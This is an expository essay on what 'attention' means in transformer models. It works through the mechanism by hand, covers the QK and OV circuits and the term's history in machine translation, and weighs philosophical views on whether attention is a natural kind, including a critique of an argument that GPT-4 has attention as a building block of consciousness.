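# What "attention" names in transformer models: one mechanism or a family of roles

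## How an attention layer works, and four uses of its name

A transformer is a neural network that breaks a text into small units and moves information between them, layer after layer, before it predicts what comes next. Attention is the operation that moves the information. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models, so most attempts to explain how such a model arrives at its output involve attention.

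People use "attention" in several senses. Suppose a model labels a film review negative, and a researcher remarks that the model attends to the word *not*. The researcher may be reporting a number read off from the computation. They may be describing the job of a component, which is to pick out negations. Or they may be giving a reason, that the model labeled the review negative because it contained *not*. The number could be right even if the claims about the job and the reason are both wrong, and a listener can't tell from the wording which claim the researcher has evidence for. This raises the question of whether "attention" names one kind of thing in all these uses, or several things that happen to share a mechanism.

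The answer matters to people who study model safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to reverse-engineer transformers, hoping to explain current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models. Researchers need true statements about causes to do this. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers conceded that their maps of a model's computation had left out why the model drew on one position in a text and not another. They said this had often kept them from understanding the central part of how the model did a task.

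### One step of attention, by hand

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector must also include information about the token's position in the text, because the basic attention operation ignores word order. Each layer then reads the vector at every position and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream ranges from a few hundred numbers wide in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

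A transformer alternates between feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and attention layers, which are the only layers that move information from one position to another. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel.

A single head starts by multiplying the residual-stream vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares queries with keys to work out how much each position should draw from each other position. It then mixes the values in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the calculation in one line:

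$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables holding the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. $K^T$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Dividing each dot product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key, gives a score. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total.

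Take the text *not very good*, with one token per word, and follow one head at the third position. Say that the query at *good* has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the keys at *not*, *very* and *good*. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now let the three value vectors be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), far shorter than real ones so that the sum fits on a line:

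$$0.67\,(1,0)+0.24\,(0,1)+0.09\,(2,2)=(0.85,\ 0.42)$$

The weights in a row sum to 1, so each is a share of a fixed total. If changing the key at *good* raises its score from 0 to 2, the weight on *not* falls from 0.67 to 0.42, even though the score at *not* stays the same. Adding 5 to all three scores changes none of the weights.

Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the softmax can put almost all the weight on one word. In the original model $d$ was 64, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. If those went straight into the softmax, *not* would receive a weight of 0.9997. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so longer vectors produce larger products. They suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its output barely responds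 to small changes, which leaves the network with very small gradients to learn from.

The mixed vector (0.85, 0.42) is too short to add to the residual stream, so the head multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, to produce a vector of the stream's full width. The head then adds this vector to the stream at *good*. Later layers that read the stream at that position therefore also receive some information from *not* and *very*.

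### Several heads and a mask

One head computes a single weighted average per position, which blurs together the information it combines. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each attention layer of their base model eight heads, each with its own matrices and 64-entry queries, keys and values. Because the stream was 512 entries wide, the eight heads together took about as much computation as one full-width head would have.

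"Attention Is All You Need" tested models with different numbers of heads on English-to-German translation, keeping the amount of computation the same. It compared them by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. One head scored 24.9, eight and sixteen heads each scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4. This is decent evidence that several heads work better than one, up to a point. It doesn't show what any particular head does, because each comparison was between whole models trained from scratch.

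Is a head even a unit that one can study alone? In the original description it barely looks like one: the layer lays the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, $W_O^{1}$, $W_O^{2}$ and so on, one for each head. If $r^{h}$ is the mixed vector from head $h$, then

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix}=W_O^{1}r^{1}+W_O^{2}r^{2}+\dots$$

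The two sides are equal, so nothing about the model changes. But the right-hand side is a sum of separate contributions, each from one head, and that makes it legitimate to ask what a given head adds to the stream. (It does not follow that each head does one intelligible thing.)

Models that generate text from left to right also need a causal mask. During training the whole text is present at once, and a position that could draw on later tokens would copy the token it is supposed to predict. The mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. In *not very good*, the position at *good* can draw on all three tokens, and the position at *very* can draw on *not* and *very*. The position at *not* can draw only on itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever the head has learned.

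Vaswani and colleagues used the mask in only one part of their translation model, which had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. Heads in the encoder could draw on the whole source sentence, while masked heads in the decoder could draw only on the translation so far. Other decoder heads took their queries from the translation and their keys and values from the source. Many current language models keep only the masked kind.

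The full table of a head's weights on one text is its attention pattern. With a causal mask, each head has 500,500 unmasked weights for a text of 1,000 tokens. The base model's decoder had 48 masked heads, in six layers of eight, so it had about 24 million such weights for a single text, and a remark about what "the model" attends to is based on only a few of them.

### Where information comes from, and what moves

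A head uses four learned matrices, and Elhage and colleagues showed that they fall into two pairs with separate work. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$, and $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ for the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the head's output. Substituting the definitions into the formula gives

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{T}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\qquad\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

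where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Queries, keys and values have dropped out of the notation; they were intermediate steps. What remains is one product, $W_Q^T W_K$, that affects only the weights, and another, $W_O W_V$, that affects only what the head writes once the weights are in place. The part of the head built on the query and key matrices is the QK circuit, and the part built on the value and output matrices is the OV circuit. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, gloss the QK side as "where is information moving to/from?" and the OV side as "what information is being moved?"

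Elhage and colleagues justified treating the two apart with a thought experiment. Run a model once and record every head's attention pattern. Run it again with those patterns frozen in place. In the simplified models they studied, which had attention layers and no feed-forward layers, the scores for possible next tokens in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the difficulty that comes from the softmax sits in the patterns. (They also left out normalisation steps and constant terms, a change they regarded as superficial.)

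The split has observable consequences. In a model with a single attention layer, a head may help complete set phrases by drawing on an earlier token. After *keep* and then *in*, it raises the probability of *mind*; after *keep* and then *at*, it raises the probability of *bay*. The QK circuit links both *in* and *at* back to *keep*, but the OV circuit receives only the information at *keep*, not whether the current word is *in* or *at*. So a head that promotes both correct phrases must also promote *keep in bay* and *keep at mind*. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their small models, and the algebra explains them without reference to what the head is "for".

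Training may couple the QK and OV circuits even though they can be separated mathematically. Jermyn and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model by comparing two sets of features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for recognisable properties of the text. They learned one set from the information and its movement between positions together, and the other from single positions, ignoring movement. The jointly learned features looked somewhat cleaner, which they took as weak evidence that the two circuits go together. In a quantitative comparison, the features learned from single positions did about as well or substantially worse over most of the range, and somewhat better at one end. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the circuits are likely coupled, but presented the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. If they are right, one can analyse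 each circuit separately but will usually need both to say what a head contributes.

### How the name arrived

The word "attention" came into language models from machine translation. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, trace the idea of imitating human attention to computer vision, where the aim was to save computation by processing only some regions of an image. But they note that the usual starting point for today's mechanisms is a 2014 translation system.

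Earlier neural translators compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, and quality dropped sharply on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio instead kept one vector per source word. Before the decoder produced each word of the translation, a small network scored every source vector against the decoder's current state, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the vectors. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the new design scored 26.75 BLEU on English-to-French translation against 17.82 for the older one, and its quality did not drop on sentences of 50 words or more.

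Bahdanau and colleagues mostly called the weights a soft alignment. Alignment was already an established term in translation for matching target words to the source words they correspond to. When their system turned *European Economic Area* into French, the weights for *zone* fell on *Area*, skipping two words, and then moved back one word at a time for the adjectives. Soft alignment was also useful for translating *the*, because a translator has to look at the next word to choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*. For *the man*, the weights spread over both words, which a strict one-to-one alignment would not allow. The word "attention" appears almost as an aside, in the remark that the design "implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder".

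In that setting, anyone who knows English and French could check the reading of the weights by judging whether *zone* goes with *Area*. But the same passage also describes a weight as reflecting the importance of a source vector in generating the next word, which no bilingual reader can confirm by looking. Each source vector also summarised the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around its own position, so a weight on the vector at *Area* was never purely a weight on the word *Area*.

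*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) credits Luong and colleagues with later replacing the small scoring network by a product of vectors, which took less computation. Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the recurrent network, which had processed sentences word by word, and built a translator that moved information between positions only through attention. Most of its heads related positions within a single text. The idea of alignment did not obviously apply there, since the position at *good* is not a translation of the word *not*. Researchers still kept the name "attention" and the habit of reading the weights as importance.

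### Operation, head, weight, explanation

*Attention Is All You Need* already uses the word in four ways. Vaswani and colleagues define an "attention function", an operation that maps a query and a set of keys and values to an output. They refer to components when they observe that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". In their diagram captions, "attentions" are the weights, drawn as coloured lines between words. They also connect attention with explanation when they suggest that it "could yield more interpretable models". They support this suggestion with a handful of diagrams, such as one in which many heads link the verb *making* to the distant words *more difficult*. The diagrams are suggestive, but the paper's experiments never disable a head in a trained model to see whether the translation changes.

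Writers since then have moved between the four uses, usually without saying so. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) introduces "*attention*, specifically, an *attention head*", as if the operation and the component were the same thing. Names for the numbers vary too. Brauwers and Frasincar use "attention score" for the number before the softmax, while *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for the number after, which most people call a weight. That mismatch is harmless once a reader has seen the formula. Treating a weight as an explanation is a more serious confusion, and an easy one to fall into. Brauwers and Frasincar define the weight as a coefficient in an average, then call it "a direct indication" of how important a vector is for the problem at hand. According to *Interpreting Transformers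 Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early interpretability research on transformers also treated weights as direct explanations of decisions.

In the earlier example, a model might label *not very good* as negative, and someone might say that the model attends to the word *not*.

As a statement about the operation, this is true but nearly uninformative. The softmax gives every unmasked position a weight above zero, so every head in the model attends to *not* from every position at or after it. The same is true of *very*. The statement would be false only for a position before the word, where the mask sets the weight to zero.

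As a statement about a weight, the sentence is incomplete until it specifies the head, the layer and the position the weight is from. A complete version would be something like "this head gives *not* a weight of 0.67 from *good*". Anyone with access to the model can check that by reading the weight, without a theory of what the head does.

As a statement about a head, the sentence means that some component has the job of finding negations. One text cannot establish that, and it may be false even if the reading of 0.67 is correct. The head might give *not* a large weight because it is the first token, which is the usual place for an attention sink, a position that collects large weights while contributing little to the output. The head might also be tracking position, since *not* stands two places before *good*, and Elhage and colleagues found heads, even in one-layer models, that mainly track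 relative position. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to move *not* around, replace it with other words, and observe the head over many texts.

Finally, as an explanation, the sentence means that the label came out negative because of *not*. The test is whether changing something about the word, or about the route its information takes, changes the label. In the worked example, replacing only the value vector at *not* with (0, 0) leaves the weight on *not* at 0.67, the largest of the three, but the mixed vector becomes (0.18, 0.42) and *not* contributes nothing to it. A word can also affect the label while getting little weight from a later head. A head in an earlier layer may already have copied the information from *not* into the stream at *good*, so the later head could put nearly all its weight on *good* and still pass on the negation that settles the label.

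*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) documents a failure of this second sort in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. The paper examines a head on a passage about a trip to Zambia that mentions Ivory Coast once. From the token *Ivory*, the head gave a weight of 0.87 to the word *a* in a phrase about having had "a real laugh". "The head attends to *a*" is a correct report of that weight but a nearly useless description of what the head responds to. When Luger and colleagues replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the weight fell to 0.08. With *Lusaka*, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and the median over the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27. They traced part of the reason to an earlier head, which had drawn on the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the passage and written Zambia-related features into the stream at *a*. The later head was responding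 to those features rather than to the article itself. These swaps account for the weight, but testing whether the model's next word depended on it would take a different experiment that measured the output.

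## What would make attention one kind of thing

"Attention" can refer to the heads, the operation they carry out, the weights that operation produces, or the explanations people build on those weights. These four uses are connected, but that doesn't make them one kind of thing, just as a baker, an oven and a loaf are connected but differ in kind.

Philosophers call a category a natural kind when it follows a division in the world and not just the convenience of the people who use it. Such categories are useful because what we learn about some members tends to hold for the others. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one sample of pure gold doesn't need to measure the next. Researchers who have worked out what one attention head does would like to know how much of it they can expect of another. That depends partly on the heads and partly on how much the members of a category must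 share for it to count as a kind, which philosophers have answered in several ways.

### Four standards for a kind

By the strictest standard, attention is one kind of thing if it has a definition, a set of conditions that every case of attention meets and nothing else does. In *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*, Taylor (2015) argues that such a definition must include all clear cases and exclude all clear non-cases, and that it must not rely, openly or covertly, on the notion it defines.

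In a transformer, the attention operation easily qualifies as one kind of thing, because engineers defined it with a formula before they built it. The formula also defines what counts as a head or a weight. It doesn't cover the use of "attention" to explain a model's output, because a recurrent network without any attention layer could also label a review negative because of the word *not*.

A category can also be well defined and still be of little use. "Superlunary object", meaning anything beyond the orbit of the moon, has a single meaning, and everything it covers shares the defining property. Astronomers have no use for the term, because knowing that something lies beyond the moon tells them almost nothing else about it. Taylor makes the same point in *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism* with the planets beyond the moon's orbit, an example he takes from the philosopher Paul Griffiths.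 In interpretability, "odd-numbered head" has a perfect definition, but the numbering is arbitrary, and nobody would expect heads 3 and 7 to behave alike because both numbers are odd. "Attention head" is surely a more useful category, but its usefulness has to come from something besides its definition.

*Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds* (Slater) recounts how philosophers of biology found that species did not fit the strict approach, on which members of a kind share an inner essence. Rival theories then multiplied, and the most influential was Richard Boyd's. As Taylor (2018) describes it in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, though a given member may lack some of them. A mechanism, usually a causal one, must produce the clustering. Because the same cause is at work in all the members,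 one can infer from some to others. Boyd also wanted the cluster to be large and useful to science, and its unity to be "causal rather than conceptual".

That last condition rules out much of what attention heads share. Every head has four learned matrices, and each row of its attention weights sums to 1, but these facts follow from the design, so we learn nothing new by finding them in another head. To meet Boyd's standard, heads would have to share further properties that the formula doesn't guarantee, and something in the architecture or the training would have to produce those properties together. The attention sink is the right sort of property, since the formula doesn't single out the first token, but one property isn't a cluster.

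Boyd doesn't say how many shared properties would be enough, and Taylor traces a stalemate in psychology to that gap. The dispute is over whether concepts, such as the concept of a spoon, form a natural kind. Daniel Weiskopf argued that they do, partly because they are all stored in long-term memory and can all combine with other concepts, as *wooden* and *spoon* do. Edouard Machery accepted both facts but rejected the conclusion. He divides concepts into prototypes, exemplars and theories, and thinks the three probably follow different rules for storage and play different roles in combination. More evidence might not settle the dispute, because Weiskopf and Machery disagree about how detailed a similarity has to be to count. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts are a natural kind.

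People could disagree about attention heads in the same way. All heads move information between positions, and someone with Weiskopf's standards might count them as one kind for that reason. Someone with Machery's standards would reply that one head tracks relative position while another completes set phrases, and would look for kinds among narrower groups of heads.

Another approach classifies things by what they do rather than how they are built. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch have few parts in common, but both keep time. By this standard, attention would not need queries and keys. The small scoring network in the 2014 translation system and the dot products in a transformer would belong together if they did the same job, but that job is hard to define. "Moving information between positions" is too broad, because recurrent networks also did that by carrying a running state from word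 to word. "Selecting what is relevant to the task" is closer to what people usually mean by attention, but the formula doesn't ensure that a head does this, so researchers would have to test each head by experiment.

Finally, a classification may depend on the interests of the people who use it. They still can't group things at will, because whether a grouping serves its purpose depends on what the world is like. Conix and Chi (2020) report in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism* that philosophers broadly agree that scientists should keep a fragmented concept if it helps them reach their aims and drop it if it doesn't, whether or not its members are alike. Biologists use "gene" in at least three ways and have split "species" into more than thirty concepts. Conix and Chi argue that both words have stayed productive because they help researchers investigate processes that they don't yet fully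 understand.

For an engineer who wants to make models run faster, all attention layers are one kind because the same code runs them. A researcher who wants to know why a model labeled a review negative may find that two heads in the same layer have nothing useful in common. Both classifications can be right for their purposes. Slater doubts that a single theory of kinds can both cover every category scientists find useful and explain how each one matches a real division in the world. If Slater is right, a claim that attention is or isn't one kind of thing needs to state its standard for what counts as one kind.

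### Psychology's dispute over the same word

Psychologists were arguing about whether attention is one thing long before transformers existed. In 1890 William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) reversed his claim in the title of their paper, *No one knows what attention is*.

Monists believe that one account covers attention in all its forms. Taylor tested several monist definitions, mostly by looking for cases they misclassify. Jesse Prinz identifies attention with availability to working memory, the store that keeps information ready for reasoning and report. Taylor's counterexample is the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who has known this for years could have reported it at any moment, so it was available to working memory even when they were not attending to it.

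Christopher Mole defines attention as "cognitive unison". A person performs a task attentively when none of the mental resources they could bring to it is busy with something else. By this definition, a driver who puts 10% of those resources into driving and leaves the rest idle is driving attentively. If she instead puts 95% into driving and spends the other 5% thinking about dinner, she isn't, which seems backwards.

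Wayne Wu proposes that attention is the selection of an input to guide a response. Someone at a tool bench can see many tools and could do many things with each, so to act at all they have to link one input to one response. Taylor objects that too many things guide a response for this to define attention. A shopper buys a can of soup partly because she believes she has a can opener at home, but she isn't attending to the can opener.

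Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, argues for the weaker claim that selection for action is sufficient for attention, whether or not it is necessary. The can opener case still challenges this claim because it is a counterexample to sufficiency. But Wu could reply that the shopper selects only the soup, not her background belief. This seems a fair reply, though it depends heavily on what "select" means.

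The entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds an argument from laboratory practice. In one classic task, people hear a different stream of speech in each ear and repeat only one of them. In another, they search a display for a red letter E. The tasks involve different senses and responses, but in both the subject selects a target in order to respond to it. The entry treats this shared structure as the concept of attention that experimenters already use, and leaves the mechanisms behind it to further research. Selection alone isn't enough, since the light-sensitive cells of the eye respond selectively to certain wavelengths and nobody counts that as attention.

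Evidence about the brain can't easily refute a monist who defines attention by its function. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, a 2024 review, summarises evidence that different forms of selective processing rest on some shared mechanisms and some separate ones. The separate mechanisms are awkward for anyone who wants a single common cause, as on Boyd's account, but a functional definition allows for them.

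Pluralists think that psychologists use several concepts of attention and are right to do so. Taylor compares two lines of research. One involved GY, a man with blindsight who was unaware of anything in part of his visual field. An arrow in the part he could see pointed to a place in the part he couldn't. If a disc then appeared at that place, GY responded faster than if it appeared elsewhere, though he never reported seeing one. The experimenters took his faster responses as a sign that he had attended to the disc, and by attention they meant a form of selection.

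The other line of research concerns "executive attention", which means resolving conflicts among thoughts, feelings and responses. Experimenters ask people which way an arrow points and measure how much slower they answer when the arrows on either side point the other way. This task requires people to select information, but as Taylor notes, so do memory experiments, and it doesn't follow that memory is a form of selection. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* takes an intermediate position, estimating that selection can account for about half of the word's current meanings.

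Some psychologists would rather stop using the word "attention". Hommel and colleagues list nearly a dozen abilities that textbooks and websites credit to attention, from ignoring misleading information to doing several tasks at once, and consider it highly unlikely that one set of mechanisms is responsible for them all. Their more serious objection is that psychologists use "attention" both for something they want to explain, that some events influence behavior more than others, and for the system that is supposed to explain it. Interpretability researchers can be circular in the same way. Saying that a head gives *not* a large weight because it attends to *not* only repeats the observation.

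One can want to retire a word without denying that the thing it names exists. Chemists abandoned "phlogiston" because there is no such substance, but astronomers have no use for "superlunary object" even though there are plenty of them. Hommel and colleagues want to drop "attention" as a label for a specific system. Britt Anderson seems to go further in his 2011 article *There Is No Such Thing as Attention*, and Taylor lists him among those who deny that attention exists. But in an abstract for *Attention* (2024), a Vision Sciences Society symposium on whether to keep the concept, Anderson rejected attention as a cause while allowing that the word might be a useful label for something that still needs explaining.

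The claim that attention doesn't exist is hard to defend for transformers, because the operation is in the code and anyone with access to the model can print the weights. Dropping the word is a more serious option. Ruth Rosenholtz, another speaker at the Vision Sciences Society symposium, had banned it in her lab for a year in order to rethink the subject from the beginning. An interpretability group that did the same would have to write "this head gives *not* a weight of 0.67 from *good*" or "replacing *not* changes the label". Its descriptions would be longer, but it would lose little else.

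### Attention as a patchwork

Taylor's pluralism has since taken a more structured form, the patchwork account, which offers a reason to keep the word. Its main example is hardness. To measure the hardness of steel, an engineer presses a point into it with a known force and measures the dent. The shallower the dent, the harder the steel. This test measures yield strength, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. It doesn't work for rubber, which springs back and would come out harder than steel, so engineers use a durometer, which measures a form of elasticity. For ceramics, they measure how fast the surface wears away. On this account, "hardness" has a slightly different meaning in each setting, and none of these meanings, or patches, is the correct one.

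Patches can differ in the scale at which they apply, the technique for measuring or manipulating the thing, the property that qualifies something as a case, and the extension, which is the set of things that qualify. Attention in psychology varies like this. Researchers may test adults' attention by checking whether they respond faster after a cue to the right place. Infants can't follow the instructions for that task, so researchers track where they look. Someone who looks straight at an object without responding any faster would be attending to it by the infant measure but not by the adult one.

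The four uses of "attention" in research on transformers differ along every dimension:

| Use | Scale | Technique | Qualifying property | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A layer's calculation | Read the code | Mixes values by softmax weights from queries and keys | Every such layer, trained or not |
| Head | One component of a trained model | Vary the texts; remove or replace its output | Plays a certain role, such as copying a repeated word | The heads that play the role |
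| Weight | Two positions, in one head, on one text | Read the number after the softmax | Takes a large share of its row | Pairs of positions |
| Explanatory claim | The model's output on an input | Change a word, or the route its information takes | The output depends on it | Parts of inputs, paired with outputs |

Strictly applied, the account makes attention in transformers a patchwork, since it requires only two meanings that differ along one dimension. But attention fits the account less well than hardness does. The patches of hardness all describe how well a material resists, for different materials, whereas a head is a component and a weight is a number it produces. Using "attention" for both is more like using "newspaper" for both a company and the paper copies it prints.

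Hardness is a much better model for weights and explanations, because both concern how much a word mattered. We can read the weight, or we can change the word and see what happens to the output, and the two methods can disagree about the same case. In the worked example, setting the value vector at *not* to zero removed the word's whole contribution to the mix but left its weight at 0.67. Someone who reads that weight as importance is like an engineer who tries the dent test on rubber and gets a high reading that doesn't measure the property they care about.

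The patchwork account also gives a reason to keep the general concept of attention, which some would drop while keeping the individual measures. Psychologists testing for attention follow a rough strategy of giving the subject several things to select from, then finding a way to measure which one the subject selected. Without the general concept, they would have had less to guide them in devising a measure for infants or for people in a brain scanner.

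Interpretability researchers arguably have a similar strategy of finding out which positions the information came from. It can lead someone from reading weights to tracing what a head writes and then to replacing that output. That is a good reason to keep "attention" as the name of a line of research, but it doesn't justify applying a finding from one row of the table to another.

### How much of the psychological sense carries over

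*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", which is broad enough that a psychologist could recognize what a transformer does as attention. Eye movements clearly fit this definition, because only the center of the retina provides fine detail and we choose where to use this limited resource by moving our eyes.

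An attention layer is flexible, since its weights change with the text, but it is hard to say what it economizes on. In its standard form, it uses as much computation on a token with a weight of 0.001 as on one with a weight of 0.9. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, contrast this with the limits of human attention. When people in one experiment counted passes in a video of a basketball game, half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. A transformer with enough hardware processes all parts of its input in parallel. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its attention is a way of extracting relationships from data rather than of coping with limited capacity.

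Lindsay finds that transformers resemble biological attention less than the older translation systems did. In those systems, the decoder's state at each step determined which source vectors it drew on, so selection depended on the needs of the task. Self-attention, in which positions draw on other positions in the same text, has no obvious counterpart to this task-driven selection. In some circumstances it only implements a convolution, a routine operation in image processing. Lindsay suggests that its closest relative in psychology is priming, as when someone who has just read "hospital" recognizes "doctor" more quickly.

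The word "limited" in Lindsay's definition fits transformers better than it first appears to. The weights in a row are shares of a fixed total, which Zhao and colleagues themselves count as a similarity to human selection. Lindsay points out that the decoder in older systems couldn't reasonably take in the whole input, so the weighted sum served as a bottleneck. It is also a bottleneck in each transformer head. In the original model, the mixed vector had 64 entries whether the text had ten tokens or a thousand. Space in that vector is limited even though computation isn't, and a head that spreads its weights evenly uses the space differently from one that puts nearly all its weight on a single token.

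"Control" is a bigger obstacle. People's goals direct their attention from the top down, while bright or sudden things capture it from the bottom up. Zhao and colleagues say that transformers have only the bottom-up route, with weights that come entirely from data, but this slightly overstates the case. Training fixes the matrices, but the weights on a given text also depend on what the text contains. A question placed before a passage can change which parts of the passage a head draws on, roughly as instructions can direct a human subject's attention.

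Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, says the difference is instead that neuroscientists tend to study the signals that direct attention separately from the processing those signals affect, whereas training a transformer shapes both together. He thinks one could interpret bottom-up attention in the brain as a variant of self-attention, though he deliberately sets aside how psychologists should define the term.

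Some artificial networks fit Lindsay's psychological definition of attention much better than the transformer does. In 2014 researchers trained one to recognize objects by taking a series of glimpses. At each step it received a small patch of the image, sharp in the middle and coarser toward the edges, and then chose where to look next. Not having to process the whole image saved computation. Lindsay likens the glimpses to human eye movements.

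### From attention heads to consciousness

The shared name can do real damage when someone uses it to move from one field to the other. Tait, Bensemann and Wang (2024), in *Is GPT-4 conscious?*, assessed the OpenAI language model GPT-4 against nine "building blocks". According to the theory they use, all nine are necessary for consciousness and together they may be sufficient. They concluded that GPT-4 was not conscious as built, for one thing because information passed through it in only one direction, but that existing technology could supply whatever was missing. One of the nine building blocks is attention, and they credited GPT-4 with it. Their reasoning comes to this:

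1. An entity must have attention to be conscious.
2. An entity has attention if it has a method for discriminating among information from its environment, attending to some of it, and selecting that part for further processing.
3. GPT-4 is a transformer, so it has attention heads.
4. An attention head discriminates among, attends to and selects parts of the information that the model receives.
5. Therefore GPT-4 has attention, and meets one of the requirements for consciousness.

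The criterion in step 2 is partly circular because it uses the phrase "attend to" to define attention. Without that phrase, the criterion depends mostly on the word "select", and the argument works only if "select" means two different things.

"Selecting" can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it means giving some positions more weight than others. Step 4 is then true, but it is true of almost any head, even in an untrained transformer whose matrices still hold random numbers, so a model could meet the attention requirement before learning anything. In the strong sense, which psychologists usually have in mind, a subject picks out one thing to deal with and leaves others aside. Step 1 is plausible because attention of this sort is at least a plausible requirement for consciousness. But the presence of heads doesn't establish that GPT-4 has it, so step 4 is not obviously true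 in this sense.

Tait and colleagues have a good reply available. They deliberately set weak requirements, accepting that any device able to take in information meets the one for perception and that any computer with ordinary memory chips meets the one for working memory. If they use "select" in the weak sense throughout, they don't equivocate. And a condition can be necessary even if simple things satisfy it.

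This fixes the logic but makes the conclusion much weaker. If the weak sense is enough, meeting the requirement is hardly a step toward consciousness, and it is harder to believe that nine such requirements could be jointly sufficient. Research on human attention would not support the requirement either, because it is about something more demanding.

Tait and colleagues also don't keep to the low bar. They write that GPT-4 meets the requirement "as ably as humans do", and they compare capacities: GPT-3, an earlier model, has 96 heads and can therefore attend to 96 parts of its environment at once, while people manage two to four. The comparison makes sense only if both figures count the same thing. The human figure is a limit on how many things a person can attend to. The number of heads isn't a count of things at all, since a single head gives some weight to every token that the mask lets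 it reach. (The largest version of GPT-3 in fact has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers.)

Step 1 is open to dispute even for people, and whether it holds depends on the concept of attention. Some researchers treat attention as the gate to consciousness. Others, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, think people can be conscious of more than they attend to. GY's results suggest that someone can attend to a thing without being conscious of it. Prinz disputes that interpretation of such experiments, but he defines attention as availability to working memory, and by that definition GY was not attending to the discs.

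A better case for attention in a language model would start from the model as a whole. Suppose someone gives it a long document and a question about one paragraph, and its answer changes when that paragraph is edited but not when the others are. The model would then be selecting information to guide a response, which is close to what Wu considers sufficient for attention. Wu's condition also requires a subject whose mind does the selecting, and this test wouldn't show that such a subject exists. But it would be evidence of selection that affects what the model does, and one could run the same test on a model with no attention heads.

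## Attention as a single operation

Every attention head in a standard transformer runs the same calculation, which is the best reason to treat attention in these models as one kind of thing. Put as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Every head computes the same form of function, and heads differ only in the numbers that fill their four matrices.
2. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions.
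3. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.
4. Therefore, anything one can prove from the form alone holds for every head, whatever it has learned, and the heads together account for everything that one position receives from another.

The premises are true by design, and the conclusion follows. Its usefulness depends on how much one can prove from the form alone.

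### What the formula guarantees

One small result concerns coordinates. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that rotating a head's queries and keys together changes none of its outputs, because their dot products stay the same. The individual entries of a query therefore have no fixed meaning. Someone who announces that the twelfth entry encodes negation has described an arbitrary choice of axes. (Models that encode position by rotating pairs of entries leave less of this freedom.)

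Another result limits how sharply a head can focus on a long text. Suppose the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a row is never more than $\delta$. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show that on a text of $n$ tokens every weight then satisfies

$$A_{ij}\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

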